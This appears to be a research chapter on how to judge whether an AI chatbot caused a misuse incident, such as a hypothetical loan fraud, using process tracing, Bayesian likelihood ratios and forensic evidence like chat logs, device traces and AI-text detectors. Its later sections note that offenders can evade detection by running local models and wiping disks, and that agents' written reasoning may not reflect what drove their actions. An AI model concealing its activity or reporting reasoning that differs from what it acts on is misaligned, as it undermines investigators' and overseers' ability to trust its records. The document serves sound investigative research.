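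In "Silver Blaze", the dog did nothing on the night the horse disappeared, which suggests that the dog knew whoever took it. Collier classes this famous clue as a straw in the wind, meaning weak evidence. He puts the bill for expensive women's clothing in the dead trainer's pocket, which suggests a motive for cheating, in the same category. Several such clues can still add up to a strong case.

Doubly decisive evidence is much rarer. The loan fraud might supply some if the bank's software made the decision and the owner had drafted accounts before he asked the chatbot. An analyst could then run the old draft through the same software. If the draft is accepted, the owner would have got the loan anyway, and if it is rejected, he needed better accounts. This assumes he would have sent that draft, but he might have improved it first with a web search.

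A test of an explanation also tests its denial. Suppose the final accounts were already complete on his laptop the day before he opened the chatbot. The AI explanation would fail a hoop test, and the rival explanation, that he did the work himself, would pass a smoking-gun test.

### Hard and easy tests

Some hoop tests are much harder to pass than others, which the table doesn't show. Mahoney (2012), in *The Logic of Process Tracing Tests in the Social Sciences*, argues that passing a hoop test supports an explanation more if the required evidence is rare. His example is Jean Drèze and Amartya Sen's claim that women in the Indian state of Kerala had unusually high status. If they did, many of them should have been able to read, and they should have lived fairly long lives. Few poor places met those conditions, so Kerala meeting them gave the claim real support.

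One test is whether the company owner used the chatbot before he forged the accounts. This test is trivial if he had used the chatbot every day for two years, but more demanding if he opened his only chatbot account the night before the forgery.

Mahoney similarly argues that failing to find a smoking gun matters more when such evidence is common in that setting. For example, if the owner pasted unedited chatbot text into everything else he wrote that month, finding none in the forged accounts counts against the AI explanation, even though he could have rewritten every line.

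### From access to outcome

For a chatbot's answer to change an outcome, the actor must have access to the chatbot, make a request, get a usable answer and adopt it. The answer must then make some step of the plan succeed, and that success must affect the outcome. The table gives tests for each part of this chain in the loan fraud, where the step is getting the accounts through the bank's routine check.

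| Part of the chain | Hoop test | Smoking-gun test |
|---|---|---|
| Access | He could use the chatbot before he sent the accounts | The provider's records show a session from his laptop in that period |
| Request | He asked about accounts before he forged them | The question contains sales figures that only he had |
| Usable answer | The chatbot gave him something the accounts needed | Someone with no more training than he had follows the saved answer and produces passable accounts |
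| Adoption | The accounts follow the answer on at least one specific point | A mistake peculiar to the answer reappears in the accounts |
| Success of the step | He could not already forge accounts that would pass | Several versions fail for the same fault, the answer deals with that fault, and the next version passes |
| Outcome | The bank would not have lent unless the accounts passed | The loan officer's notes give the corrected accounts as the reason for reversing a refusal |

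Chat logs can settle much of the top half of this table. They show that he used the system, and they may show what it told him. Uplift depends on the bottom half, which needs evidence about the man and the bank. Even a complete chat history may not show whether the chatbot's help changed the outcome.

The hoop test for his existing skill depends on which aspect of the outcome the analyst is testing. If the claim is that he would have got no loan without the chatbot, he must have lacked both the skill to forge the accounts and any other way of getting them. If the claim is only that he got the loan sooner, it could hold even if he were a trained accountant. The analyst would then need evidence that the chatbot finished the work faster than he could have, and that the bank decided earlier as a result.

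The abolished note is a smoking gun only if it is peculiar to the chatbot's answer. Language models learn from web pages, so the mistake may come from a page that the owner could also have read. It may also appear in his company's old accounts. An analyst should check both before relying on the note. If the mistake turns out to be common, the note is only weak evidence, a straw in the wind.

Evidence that someone failed repeatedly and then succeeded after getting an AI's answer has a different weakness. People tend to ask for help when they are stuck, so failures before the request are expected whether or not the answer helps. People also learn from failure, so the next attempt might have worked anyway. The evidence is much stronger if every earlier attempt failed at the same point and the answer dealt with exactly that point. It is stronger still if the successful attempt came soon afterwards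 and nothing else had changed.

Tracing a causal chain can also put an upper limit on an effect. *Process Tracing: Defining the Undefinable?* (Clarke, 2023) describes Henry Brady's study of the 2000 US presidential election in Florida. Television networks declared Al Gore the winner there 12 minutes before voting ended in the state's western counties, which strongly favoured George W. Bush. John Lott had estimated statistically that Bush lost between 7,500 and 37,500 votes because of premature reports. Brady started with 379,000 voters and estimated that at most 4,200 of them had not yet voted. Of those, he estimated that at most 840 heard the news, at most 560 of those supported Bush, and at most 56 of those stayed away because of it.

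The two estimates measure slightly different things, because Lott also counted an earlier false report that the polls had closed. Clarke adds that Brady's figures aren't a chain of causes, since the number of voters did not cause the number who heard the news. Still, the method is useful for misuse incidents with many victims. Suppose a fraudster sends false invoices to 40 firms, and a chatbot writes the letters for 12 of them. Five of those 12 firms pay, but at three of the five a clerk pays without opening the letter. If the chatbot didn't help him in any other way, it can account for at most two victims.

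### General knowledge from outside the case

Mahoney points out that a test is only as strong as the generalisation it relies on from outside the case. For example, the dates of the chat and the accounts can rule out the AI explanation because nobody disputes that causes come before their effects.

Other tests in the chain depend on more doubtful generalisations. To conclude that the owner could not have forged the accounts alone, an analyst needs to know how well people with his training usually do so without help. To treat the abolished note as a smoking gun, the analyst needs to know how often it appears in accounts written without a chatbot. Mahoney says that a test becomes a straw in the wind if its generalisation is only roughly true. If the generalisation is false, the conclusion may be badly wrong even when the evidence from the case is good.

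A generalisation that is close to a platitude can support a firm conclusion because it is so obvious. Mahoney's example, from Theda Skocpol's work on revolutions, is that peasants can have strong communities only if they hold some land and have some freedom from landlords. Prussian peasants east of the Elbe had at most tiny plots and lived under close supervision, so they did not have strong communities.

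Generalisations about AI go out of date unusually fast. The claim that "a chatbot couldn't have written this" may have stopped being true within a year as new models came out. An analyst who uses it as a hoop test has to check whether it was true of the model the actor used, on the date the actor used it.

### Whether it happened, and whether it was the cause

According to Mahoney, the tests can show whether the supposed cause occurred, whether the outcome occurred, and whether one caused the other. Skocpol's argument about Prussia is an example of the first use, since it shows that a possible cause of revolution was missing there.

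It is easy to skip checking whether the outcome happened. A hacker may boast of a theft that never took place. If the supposed victim's systems show no sign of intrusion and none of the data ever surfaces, there may be no outcome for AI to have caused.

To show that one event caused another, Mahoney looks for a step that links them. His example is Barrington Moore's argument that England became a democracy partly because landowners had enclosed common land and so destroyed the traditional peasantry. Moore compared countries and concluded that none could democratise while a powerful traditional peasantry survived. He also argued that England's peasantry would have survived without the enclosures. If both claims are right, England could not have become a democracy without the enclosures. By the same reasoning, if the owner needed the chatbot's answer to produce passable accounts, and needed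 passable accounts to get the loan, he needed the answer to get the loan.

This reasoning is valid when "needed" expresses a general rule, as it does for Moore. It can fail when "needed" means only that things would have gone differently in this one case. Suppose the chatbot's answer is so bad that the owner notices and phones his cousin, a bookkeeper, who redoes the accounts. He would not have phoned her without the bad answer, and if she had not helped, he would have sent the bad accounts and the bank would have refused. But if he had never asked the chatbot, he would have used an old template that the bank would have accepted. Each link holds, but the chatbot made no difference to whether he got the loan. So an analyst who has tested each link still has to test whether the first event in the chain made a difference to the last.

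A more basic objection is also that evidence that each step happened doesn't show that one step caused the next. In *Process Tracing and the Problem of Evaluating Causal Relationships Within a Case*, Wang (2026) takes this objection from the philosopher Rosa Runhardt. Runhardt criticizes a study of the Second Chechen War that found that foreign fighters arrived, schools and training camps followed, and then suicide bombings began. The study did not examine what would have happened without the fighters. Runhardt wants researchers to compare such a case with similar ones where the supposed cause was missing.

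Wang replies that sufficiently similar cases are hard to find, and that a cause often leaves traces in the details of its effect. His example is Vesla Weaver's study of the harsh American crime laws of the late 1960s. Weaver argues that conservative politicians promoted these laws to regain control over racial policy after the civil rights movement's victories, rather than simply responding to public anger. One law sent federal police money to state governments, although the original plan was to send it to cities. Ordinary voters had no reason to know or care about the change, but it mattered a great deal to politicians who wanted to keep the money away from liberal and Black city officials.

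The abolished note in the forged accounts is a trace of this kind. Wang's reply works well for the adoption link, because the note shows where the owner got his material, but it doesn't show that the bank would have refused him without that material. Such a trace can establish that the chatbot was a cause in the NESS sense while leaving open whether its use was incidental.

Runhardt's demand for a comparison therefore still applies to the last two links. The comparison can sometimes come from inside the case. The owner's earlier failed attempts show how he did without the chatbot, and they are a closer comparison than another forger's attempts would be. Where he made no earlier attempt, the analyst has to compare him with similar people working without AI, which gives a less certain answer.

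### When AI and human skill both matter

So far, this section has treated the AI explanation and its rival as mutually exclusive, so evidence for one counted against the other. Zaks (2017), in *Relationships Among Rivals (RAR)*, argues that this is the wrong model for most research because mutually exclusive explanations are "exceedingly rare" in social science, and that the existing guidance on process tracing covered only them. Zaks re-examined a well-known study of the Fashoda crisis, an 1898 confrontation between Britain and France. Once she allowed for rivals that could both be true, the same evidence could support new and sometimes contradictory conclusions.

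The problem is acute for AI misuse because people usually combine AI with their own skill. Suppose the police find that the owner has a bookkeeping diploma. If the question is who worked out how to make the accounts convincing, the diploma is evidence for the owner over the chatbot. If he did the layout and the chatbot supplied the figures, the diploma is weak evidence about the chatbot's part. It might even support the AI explanation, because someone with training asks better questions and notices bad answers. An analyst who automatically counts human skill as evidence against the AI explanation will therefore sometimes count evidence for it as evidence against it.

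One solution is to rewrite the explanations so that only one can be true. For the owner's skill and the chatbot's answer, there are four possibilities:

- The answer was enough, and his skill was not.
- His skill was enough, and the answer was not.
- He needed both.
- Either would have been enough.

The AI changed whether he got the loan if the chatbot's answer alone was enough or if he needed both the answer and his own skill, but not if his skill would have been enough. His diploma makes it more likely that he could have managed alone, but he may still have needed both. An old draft that failed the bank's check would be better evidence, since it suggests that his skill was not enough. "Skill" should also include any substitute he would have found without the chatbot, or the analyst may wrongly conclude that he needed the AI.

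The same problem affects doubly decisive tests. According to the usual account, evidence that is both certain and unique confirms one explanation and eliminates the others. The political scientist Ingo Rohlfing objects that evidence only one explanation predicts may still be compatible with the others. In a study of electoral fraud in nineteenth-century Germany, for instance, landowners might have taken over the local administration, threatened the people who depended on them, or both. Proof that they ran the administration wouldn't rule out threats. Rohlfing worked through ten ways two hypotheses can be related and found that only four allow a doubly decisive test. Besides certainty and uniqueness, he proposes asking whether the explanations' predictions exclude each other.

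Mahoney partly anticipates this. He says that a doubly decisive test is several tests that share one piece of evidence, with a separate generalisation for each explanation. Rohlfing's objection goes further and is right about most misuse incidents. A chatbot's peculiar mistake in the forged accounts may prove that the owner copied from the chatbot, but his cousin may still have done most of the work. The analyst needs separate evidence to rule her out.

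### How finely to divide the chain

A sceptic can always ask for another link in the causal chain, so an analyst who needs separate evidence for every link will never finish. For example, between receiving an answer and adopting it, the owner had to read it, understand it, believe it and decide to use it, and there are further steps between any two of those.

The usual reply is to stop when the remaining links are obvious. Mahoney notes that generalisations connecting events close in time are often little more than truisms, such as that people facing a crisis seek change. Clarke reports that many methodologists want each link to describe a regular, well-understood activity, such as people acting on what they want and believe. If the owner wanted the loan and believed the bank checked a certain figure, nobody needs further proof of why he changed it.

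This reply holds for some short links but not all. A person may understand an answer within seconds of reading it, but many people read answers without understanding them. The analyst would need some sign of understanding, such as a sensible follow-up question or a correct change to a part of the accounts that the answer did not mention.

It also makes sense to divide a link into smaller steps only where the rival explanations disagree. If everyone accepts that the owner typed the accounts himself, there is no point in reconstructing the typing. But suppose one explanation is that the bank lent because the accounts were convincing, and another is that the loan officer owed the owner a favour. Investigators then need to look more closely at the gap between the routine check and the loan to find out who opened the file, how long they spent on it, and whether the officer had approved the loan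 before the accounts arrived.

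## How much should each piece of evidence change the verdict?

Suppose the owner of the failing company had no training in bookkeeping, and his forged accounts passed the bank's check right after he followed a suggestion from the chatbot. The explanation that he needed the AI then passes a hoop test and a smoking-gun test. But an analyst can't tell from the tests alone how confident to be after both results, or what to conclude when an explanation passes one test and fails another. Political scientists who wanted an answer turned to Bayes' rule, an eighteenth-century formula for updating a probability given new evidence.

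### Bayes' rule in odds form

Take two rival explanations: the owner needed the AI to get the loan, or he would have got it without any AI. The *odds* on the first explanation are its probability divided by the probability of the second. A probability of 0.30 therefore means odds of 0.30/0.70, or about 0.43. The *likelihood ratio* of a piece of evidence is how probable it is if the first explanation is true, divided by how probable it is if the second is true. Bayes' rule is then:

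posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds before the evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds after it. The probability is the odds divided by one plus the odds. A likelihood ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio below 1 counts against the AI explanation. So evidence that fits the AI explanation well can still make it less probable, if the evidence fits the rival explanation even better.

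*Bayesian Answers* (Humphreys and Jacobs 2023) applies the rule to a question of the same form. An authoritarian regime has collapsed after an economic crisis, and a researcher wants to know whether the crisis brought it down or it would have fallen anyway. Crises may topple regimes by leaving them too little money to reward their supporters. In that case, a drop in those rewards soon after the crisis is more probable if the crisis caused the collapse. The researcher needs a prior probability that the crisis was the cause, plus the probability of finding such a drop under each explanation.

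People easily confuse the probability of the evidence given an explanation with the probability of the explanation given the evidence. Humphreys and Jacobs illustrate this with a disease that affects 1 person in 100 and a test that is right 99% of the time. Of 10,000 people, 99 of the 100 who are sick test positive, but so do 99 of the 9,900 who are healthy, so someone with a positive result has a 50% chance of being ill. Similarly, even if 95% of the fraudsters who needed AI were unskilled, an unskilled fraudster who used AI may well not have needed it.

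### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. Before looking at the evidence about the owner, the analyst estimates a 0.30 probability that the owner needed the AI.

The first clue is that he had no relevant skill. If he needed the AI, the analyst gives this a probability of 0.95 rather than 1 because a trained bookkeeper who lacked one vital detail could also have needed it. If he didn't need the AI, the probability is 0.50, because many unskilled people could have succeeded with a friend's help. The likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.50, or 1.9.

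The second clue is that he succeeded right after a specific suggestion by the chatbot. This has a probability of only 0.40 if he needed the AI, because help is often gradual and the decisive moment may leave no record. If he didn't need it, the probability is 0.05. The ratio is 0.40/0.05, or 8. So:

0.43 × 1.9 × 8 ≈ 6.5, and 6.5/7.5 ≈ 0.87

The two clues raise the probability from 0.30 to about 0.87. The first clue alone would have raised it only to 0.45.

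Suppose the owner turns out to have been a skilled forger, and nobody has looked for the second clue. The analyst uses the probabilities of *not* finding the first clue, which are 0.05 and 0.50, so the ratio is 0.1. The odds fall to 0.043 and the probability to about 0.04. If the second clue then turned up, the probability would rise only to 0.26.

### The four tests on one scale

The first clue is a hoop test and the second is a smoking gun, but the calculation doesn't depend on those names. The next table represents each kind of test as a pair of probabilities and shows how looking for the evidence changes a prior of 0.30.

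| Test | Probability of the evidence if AI was needed | Probability if it was not | Ratio if found | Ratio if missing | 0.30 becomes, if found | 0.30 becomes, if missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.5 | 0.67 | 0.39 | 0.22 |
| Hoop | 0.95 | 0.50 | 1.9 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.04 |
| Smoking gun | 0.40 | 0.05 | 8 | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.21 |
| Doubly decisive | 0.95 | 0.05 | 19 | 0.05 | 0.89 | 0.02 |

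Either probability can take any value between 0 and 1, so the tests have no sharp borders between them. If the 0.05 in the smoking-gun row rises gradually to 0.30, the smoking-gun test becomes a straw-in-the-wind test. *A Set-Theoretic Approach to Bayesian Process Tracing* describes the tests as "zones in a continuous space".

In *Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing*, Fairfield and Charman (2017) argue for dropping names such as "smoking gun" because evidence differs in degree, not type. They point out that Bennett illustrated a smoking gun with probabilities of 0.20 and 0.05, a ratio of 4, which they consider too weak for the name. Two analysts could agree on both probabilities and still disagree about whether the evidence is a smoking gun.

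The names do help analysts remember that a clue can be weak evidence when found but strong evidence when missing. Humphreys and Jacobs describe a clue that has a 0.999 probability of appearing if the explanation is true and a 0.333 probability if it is false. Finding it multiplies the odds in favor of the explanation by 3, which is "barely worth mentioning" on a standard scale. If investigators look for it and it isn't there, the odds against the explanation rise 667-fold.

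### The same sum in decibels

Fairfield and Charman recommend working in decibels, the unit of loudness. Following the statistician I. J. Good, they define the *weight of evidence* as ten times the base-10 logarithm of the likelihood ratio. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so the calculation for the owner becomes:

−3.7 (prior) + 2.8 (first clue) + 9.0 (second clue) = 8.1 decibels

This equals odds of about 6.5, and so again a probability of 0.87.

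They prefer this scale because they think people judge changes in belief much as they judge changes in loudness, in proportion to the existing level. I. J. Good thought that one decibel, the step from even odds to about 5 to 4, was the smallest change in belief anyone could reliably judge. Fairfield and Charman treat about 30 decibels as decisive, which is a ratio of 1,000 and, in sound, the difference between a quiet bedroom and a conversation. The owner's two clues add up to less than 12 decibels, so by this standard the evidence behind the probability of 0.87 is moderate.

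### Counting the same evidence twice

Multiplying the ratios is correct only if each one takes account of the evidence already included. If the police report that the owner succeeded right after the chatbot's suggestion, and the chatbot's developer publishes a report that agrees, both reports describe the same chat log. Provided the police read the log correctly, the developer would almost certainly report the same thing whether or not the owner needed the AI. The second report therefore has a ratio of about 1, and the probability stays at 0.87. The ratio would be higher only if there was real doubt about whether the police had misread the log. An analyst who treats the reports as two separate clues multiplies by 8 twice and wrongly arrives at 0.98.

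Evidence from different sources can still be dependent. Fairfield and Charman describe an informant interviewed in December who tells the same story as a newspaper article from May. The interview can't have influenced the article, but the informant may have read the article, so someone who has heard the informant should be less surprised to find it. They conclude that dependence is a relation between pieces of evidence under a particular explanation, not a property of the sources.

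Even the two clues in the worked example may be dependent, although one comes from the owner's training records and the other from his chats. An unskilled man may ask the chatbot about every difficulty, so whatever finally works will tend to follow one of its suggestions. Suppose this raises the probability of the second clue from 0.05 to 0.08 for an unskilled man who didn't need the AI. The ratio for that clue then falls from 8 to 5, and the final probability from 0.87 to 0.80.

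### A vague rival

The explanation that the owner "would have got the loan anyway" covers several possible stories, and the evidence may be much more likely under some than others. Fairfield and Charman imagine finding a suspect's glove at a murder scene. The glove proves little if the only other suspect is a bitter former spouse who could have planted it, but it is strong evidence if the only other suspect is a stranger.

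Fairfield and Charman found an equally large difference in a real case. In 2005, Chile's right-wing opposition agreed to abolish a tax subsidy for the rich, and Fairfield had argued that the president forced it to agree by making the subsidy an election issue about inequality. The right had blocked the same reform several times before. Fairfield and Charman weighed this evidence at 30 decibels against the rival explanation that Chile's institutions encourage consensus, because those institutions had not changed. They weighed it at only 3 decibels against the rival explanation that wealthy voters no longer had much use for the subsidy.

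In the owner's case, the vague rival explanation hides a serious mistake. The figure of 0.05 for the second clue makes sense if the chatbot's suggestion contributed nothing, for instance because a friendly loan officer would have approved any accounts. But the suggestion may have fixed the accounts, even though he would have found the same advice on the web without it. The probability of success right after the suggestion would then be 0.40, the same as if he had needed the AI.

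Suppose the analyst splits the 0.70 for "not needed" into 0.50 for the first story and 0.20 for the second, and leaves the first clue at 0.50 in both. For each explanation, the analyst multiplies the prior by the probabilities of the two clues:

- AI needed: 0.30 × 0.95 × 0.40 = 0.114
- The suggestion contributed nothing: 0.50 × 0.50 × 0.05 = 0.0125
- The web would have done as well: 0.20 × 0.50 × 0.40 = 0.04

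Dividing the first result by the total gives 0.68, well below 0.87. A man who would have turned to the web for advice probably lacked the skill too. If the first clue also has a probability of 0.95 in that story, the answer drops to 0.56. The second clue is good evidence that the chatbot's advice worked, but it can't show that the owner had no substitute.

Humphreys and Jacobs are more tolerant of vague rival explanations. They see no logical problem in comparing "guilty" with "not guilty" without listing who else might have done it, though they accept that a list may help. They are right about the logic, because the probability of the evidence under "not needed" is an average over the separate stories, weighted by how probable each is. But an analyst who hasn't thought of the web story will get that average wrong.

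### Choosing the prior

The same two clues lead to different conclusions from different starting points:

| Prior probability that AI was needed | After finding both clues | After the first clue fails, with the second not looked for |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.63 | 0.01 |
| 0.30 | 0.87 | 0.04 |
| 0.60 | 0.96 | 0.13 |

An analyst who finds both clues will think it more likely than not that the owner needed the AI, unless their prior was below about 0.06. But a prior of 0.10 leads to 0.63 and a prior of 0.60 leads to 0.96, which could justify very different decisions. Lawyers who have already seen the clues can easily choose the prior that gives the answer they want, so the developer's lawyer can start from 0.10 and the bank's from 0.60.

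Fairfield and Charman offer several defences against this. The analyst can explain the background knowledge behind the prior, give every explanation an equal prior, or run the calculation from several priors. The analyst can also publish only the likelihood ratios and let readers supply their own priors. For the Chilean case, *Explicit Bayesian Analysis in Qualitative Case Research* (Fairfield and Charman, 2017) used three sets of priors, including those of an imaginary sceptic who gave Fairfield's explanation a probability of 0.0003%.

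Equal priors depend on how the analyst divides up the possibilities. With two explanations, "AI needed" starts at 0.50. If the analyst splits the rival explanation into the loan officer, the web and a cousin, "AI needed" starts at 0.25, though nothing about the owner has changed. Controlled studies of how much AI helps people can sometimes provide a better starting point. Any prior must leave out whatever the analyst will later count as a clue. An analyst who sets a high prior because the owner was unskilled can't then multiply the odds by 1.9 for the same reason.

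How much a test changes the verdict also depends on the prior. In the supplement to their earlier paper *Mixing Methods*, Humphreys and Jacobs show that finding a smoking gun changes beliefs most when the prior is around 20% to 40%, and that failing a hoop test changes them most when it is around 60% to 80%. If the analyst had been 95% sure that the owner needed the AI, learning that he was a skilled forger would reduce that probability to 66%. Failing a hoop test eliminates an explanation only if the evidence was certain to be there had the explanation been true, or if the explanation was already doubtful.

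### When missing evidence counts

Missing evidence changes the odds only if investigators looked for it. In the worked example, the probability that an unskilled owner needed the AI is 0.45 if nobody checks what came just before his success. It falls to 0.34 if investigators check and find no suggestion from the AI. If a report says only that there is "no evidence", readers can't tell whether anyone looked.

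A failed search matters more if it was likely to succeed. Suppose investigators suspect that a different fraudster used AI, but they find no trace of it in complete records from his devices and every AI service he could have reached. The probability of finding a trace is 0.98 if he needed AI and 0.40 if he didn't, since some people use AI without needing it. The likelihood ratio for finding nothing is 0.02/0.60, or about 0.03, which reduces a prior of 0.30 that he needed AI to about 0.01.

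But he might instead have downloaded a model, run it on his own computer and wiped the disk. If half of all AI use would go undetected this way, the probabilities of finding a trace halve to 0.49 and 0.20. The ratio for finding nothing is now 0.51/0.80, or 0.64, and the prior of 0.30 falls only to 0.21. Finding nothing is therefore only weak evidence in this case, unlike in the first.

Missing evidence is also useful for testing the steps between cause and outcome. *The Use of Clues*, a set of slides on causal models, concludes that finding an intermediate step is of "quite limited value" for showing what caused an outcome, especially in a long chain, but that failing to find one can be powerful evidence.

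For the same reason, investigators who have time to look for only one clue shouldn't choose it by ratio alone. Humphreys and Jacobs compare a clue with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 to one with 0.099 and 0.001. Both have a ratio of 99 if found. Starting from even odds, searching for the first should remove about 95% of the uncertainty, measured as variance, and searching for the second only about 5%, because that search will usually find nothing. By the same measure, starting from the prior of 0.30, checking the owner's skill should remove about 18% of the uncertainty and looking for the chatbot's suggestion about 20%, even though the clues' ratios are 1.9 and 8.

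### Are the numbers false precision?

The numbers in the worked example are the analyst's guesses. For instance, nobody has counted how often fraudsters who don't need AI happen to succeed right after a chatbot's suggestion. If the true figure is 0.02 instead of 0.05, the answer rises from 0.87 to 0.94, and if it is 0.10, the answer falls to 0.77. Reporting "87%" would therefore overstate the method's accuracy.

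Fairfield and Charman, who advocate the method, accept much of this. They write that putting numbers on vague words "may simply disguise that ambiguity with false precision". They add that a range of probabilities doesn't solve the problem, because someone still has to choose its ends. They also warn that when some clues favour one explanation and others its rival, small changes in arbitrary numbers can reverse the conclusion. The work is also laborious, and their appendix on the Chilean reform is longer than Fairfield's original article, which covered three other cases too.

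Their main reply is that numbers let readers see where they disagree. An analyst who writes that the owner's success right after the suggestion "strongly suggests" that he needed the AI has judged how often that would happen if he didn't need it, but readers can't see that judgement. Once the analyst writes 0.05, a critic can object that the web would have done as well, and that on that explanation the figure should be closer to 0.40. They can then argue about how easily this man could have found the advice. Fairfield and Charman add that analysts can state their assumptions without numbers, so transparency alone is not a reason to calculate.

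This reply is convincing for a few important clues, as long as the analyst varies the doubtful numbers and reports how the results change. Some conclusions change little. If the owner was a skilled forger and nobody has looked for the second clue, the probability that he needed the AI stays below 0.10 whether the first clue's 0.95 should have been 0.90 or 0.99. The figure of 0.87 is much less stable, since adding one more rival explanation reduced it to 0.68.

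Better data could eventually replace some of the guesses. In *Mixing Methods*, Humphreys and Jacobs (2015) combine evidence from within cases with data from many cases, and learn from the data how informative each clue is. With enough well-documented frauds, researchers could estimate how often people without training succeed with and without a chatbot. For a single incident, though, Fairfield and Charman point out that uncertainty about a clue's probabilities doesn't change the result, because the calculation uses only their average values.

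### Do analysts agree?

Fairfield and Charman hold that rational people with the same information must assign the same probabilities, but they concede that some subjectivity is inevitable in qualitative research. They and Bennett disagreed even about the prior probabilities for Tannenwald's study of the nuclear taboo. Bennett had written that the study's three main explanations seemed equally plausible at first glance, but then gave the taboo a prior of 40%. Fairfield and Charman argue that equal plausibility means a prior of one third for each.

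There is little direct evidence on whether Bayesian analysts agree, and much of it comes from people who favour the method. *Bayesian reasoning for qualitative replication analysis* reanalyses published research on climate politics. Its analysis of selected evidence from one prominent article largely matched the original conclusions, while its more detailed examination of other work gave a contrasting result. The method therefore doesn't always confirm what researchers already believed. But the paper compares a Bayesian analysis with conventional ones, so it can't show whether two Bayesian analysts would agree.

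Training is another obstacle. Fairfield and Charman report from their own teaching that a day or two of intensive workshops is not enough for people to learn to apply the method successfully, and that their reasoning may get worse before it gets better. *Understanding Bayesianism*, a reply to critics of the method, is much more positive about what the method can do for qualitative research. A direct test would be to give several trained analysts the same incident file, have them assign likelihood ratios separately, and compare the results clue by clue.

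## What evidence of AI use do investigators have, and how reliable is it?

An incident file rarely covers the whole chain from access to outcome. The company owner's laptop may show what he asked the chatbot, but the reasons for the loan are in the bank's records. The table lists seven kinds of evidence and the links that each can help establish.

| Evidence | Links it can help establish | What it leaves out | Who controls it |
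|---|---|---|---|
| Chat logs held by the developer | Access, request, usable answer | What the person read, believed or did afterwards | The developer, unless a court orders disclosure |
| Seized devices and search histories | Access to adoption, and sometimes the use of substitutes | Anything deleted, encrypted or done on another device | Police |
| Files left on attackers' servers | Adoption, success of the step | Often the conversations with the AI | Whoever finds the server, usually a security company |
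| Features of code or text | Adoption | The request, and how much the AI helped | Anyone with a copy and a detector |
| The offender's testimony | Any link, including what the offender would have done otherwise | Whatever the offender forgets or hides | The offender and defence lawyers |
| Developers' threat reports | The same links as the logs they summarise | The rest of the logs, and the victim's side | The developer |
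| Material disclosed in court | Any link | Whatever neither side requested, or the judge sealed | The judge and the parties |

### Chat logs

A developer's log records what someone typed, what the system answered and when. It doesn't show whether the person read the answer, believed it or used it. They may have ignored it and asked someone else. People also lie to chatbots about who they are and why they are asking, so a log is weak evidence of what they intended.

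Developers don't keep logs forever. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) reports that Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a breach of its rules. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered some customers agreements under which they normally stored nothing. If the bank discovered the forgery after six months and nobody had flagged the owner's account, the developer might have no log to hand over. The missing log wouldn't be evidence that he hadn't used the chatbot.

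Police often release the questions an offender asked a chatbot without releasing its answers, as they did after the Las Vegas explosion. People outside the investigation then can't tell whether the chatbot gave the offender anything usable, so they can't test the rest of the causal chain between the chatbot and the outcome either.

Logs from AI agents can cover more of the chain, because an agent carries out steps itself. Talos, Cisco's security research group, studied prompt logs that hackers and fraudsters had left on their own machines. In one, an agent tried about 1.9 million passwords on a website without a successful login, so the log shows that the operator used the AI's work and that the step failed. In another, AI wrote a series of promotional emails for a bulk-mail operation, but Talos points out that the log doesn't confirm that anyone sent them.

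*Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (Gruber and Hilgert, 2026) examined the traces that OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant, leaves on a computer. An investigator can often follow a user's request through the agent's written reasoning to the action it took. However, OpenClaw doesn't save the full context the model had at that moment, and the written reasoning may not reflect what determined the action. Identical requests also left different traces. When asked for a reminder, the agent sometimes created a scheduled job and sometimes edited a text file. A missing trace is therefore weaker evidence than it would be with ordinary software.

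OpenClaw can also pass work to a second agent, whose transcript labels the first agent's instructions as coming from a user. An investigator who overlooked this could attribute the AI's plan to the offender and underestimate how much the AI contributed.

### Devices and servers

A seized device can fill gaps in the developer's records. *Digital Forensic Investigation of the ChatGPT Windows Application* (2025), for example, covers the recovery of chat logs, cached files and metadata from a computer on which someone used ChatGPT.

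Devices matter most when the offender ran a model locally, because there may be no company log. In *Forensic Implications of Localized AI*, Murtuza (2026) calls this a potential "evidentiary blind spot" and examines three programs for running models on a personal computer. LM Studio keeps conversations on the device, so police who seize the device may get a fuller record than a cloud service would have kept. llama.cpp has no standard location for its files, which makes them harder to find. Murtuza assumes that the suspect hasn't encrypted the disk or shredded any files, but a careful offender might do both.

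Search histories are especially useful because they are among the few records of what a person did besides asking an AI. If he had already read the same advice on a web page, he probably didn't need the chatbot's answer. If he had searched for two weeks without fixing a fault in his drafts, the answer looks more important. An empty search history is harder to interpret, since he may have gone straight to the chatbot only because it was easier.

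Attackers sometimes leave their tools and notes on servers where others can find them, which is how Amazon's security team recovered one attacker's files. Such files show what the attacker built and whether it worked, but they may not show what the AI contributed. In one of Talos's cases, an attacker took over other people's file-sharing programs to mine cryptocurrency on their computers. The operation had 582 machines mining at its peak, and the attacker's wallet received payments. The attacker used AI for a lot of other work on the same servers, but none of the recovered conversations connected AI to the mining tools. An analyst who saw the AI sessions alongside the mining income could easily assume, without direct evidence, that AI had helped with the mining.

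Recovered files also come disproportionately from careless attackers, since careful ones don't leave their logs where a security company can find them. If careless attackers tend to be less skilled, investigators who rely on these files will overestimate how often attackers need AI.

### Identifying AI-written text and code

Without logs, an analyst can still examine a fraudulent letter or a piece of malware for signs that AI wrote it. This now works well for ordinary English prose. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) reports false-positive rates near zero on 9,687 human-written English documents, and the best general-purpose models match detectors trained for the task.

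Detectors make far more mistakes on other kinds of text. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), a detector set to flag 1% of human text flagged 4.5% of English-only control pages and 28.5% of bilingual ones. The study counts all of these as false alarms, which somewhat overstates the error. *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026) found that one public detector flagged 81.4% of human-written passages in Kazakh. Even if that detector caught every AI-written passage, a flag would multiply the odds of AI use by only 1/0.814, or about 1.2. For the bilingual pages, a flag could multiply the odds by at most 3.5. Many offenders don't write in English, so investigators can't assume the good results apply to their case.

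Code is harder to classify than English prose. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Tokens to Files*, built a detector for files in which AI wrote any part, and tested it on code from recent models such as Claude Opus 5. With the threshold set to flag 1% of human-written files, their best version found about 48% of the files with AI-written parts. Six existing statistical methods each found less than 1%. Xu and colleagues also ran their detector on 19,445 real files from before 2022, when few programmers had AI assistants, and it wrongly flagged between 0.55% and 0.81% of them.

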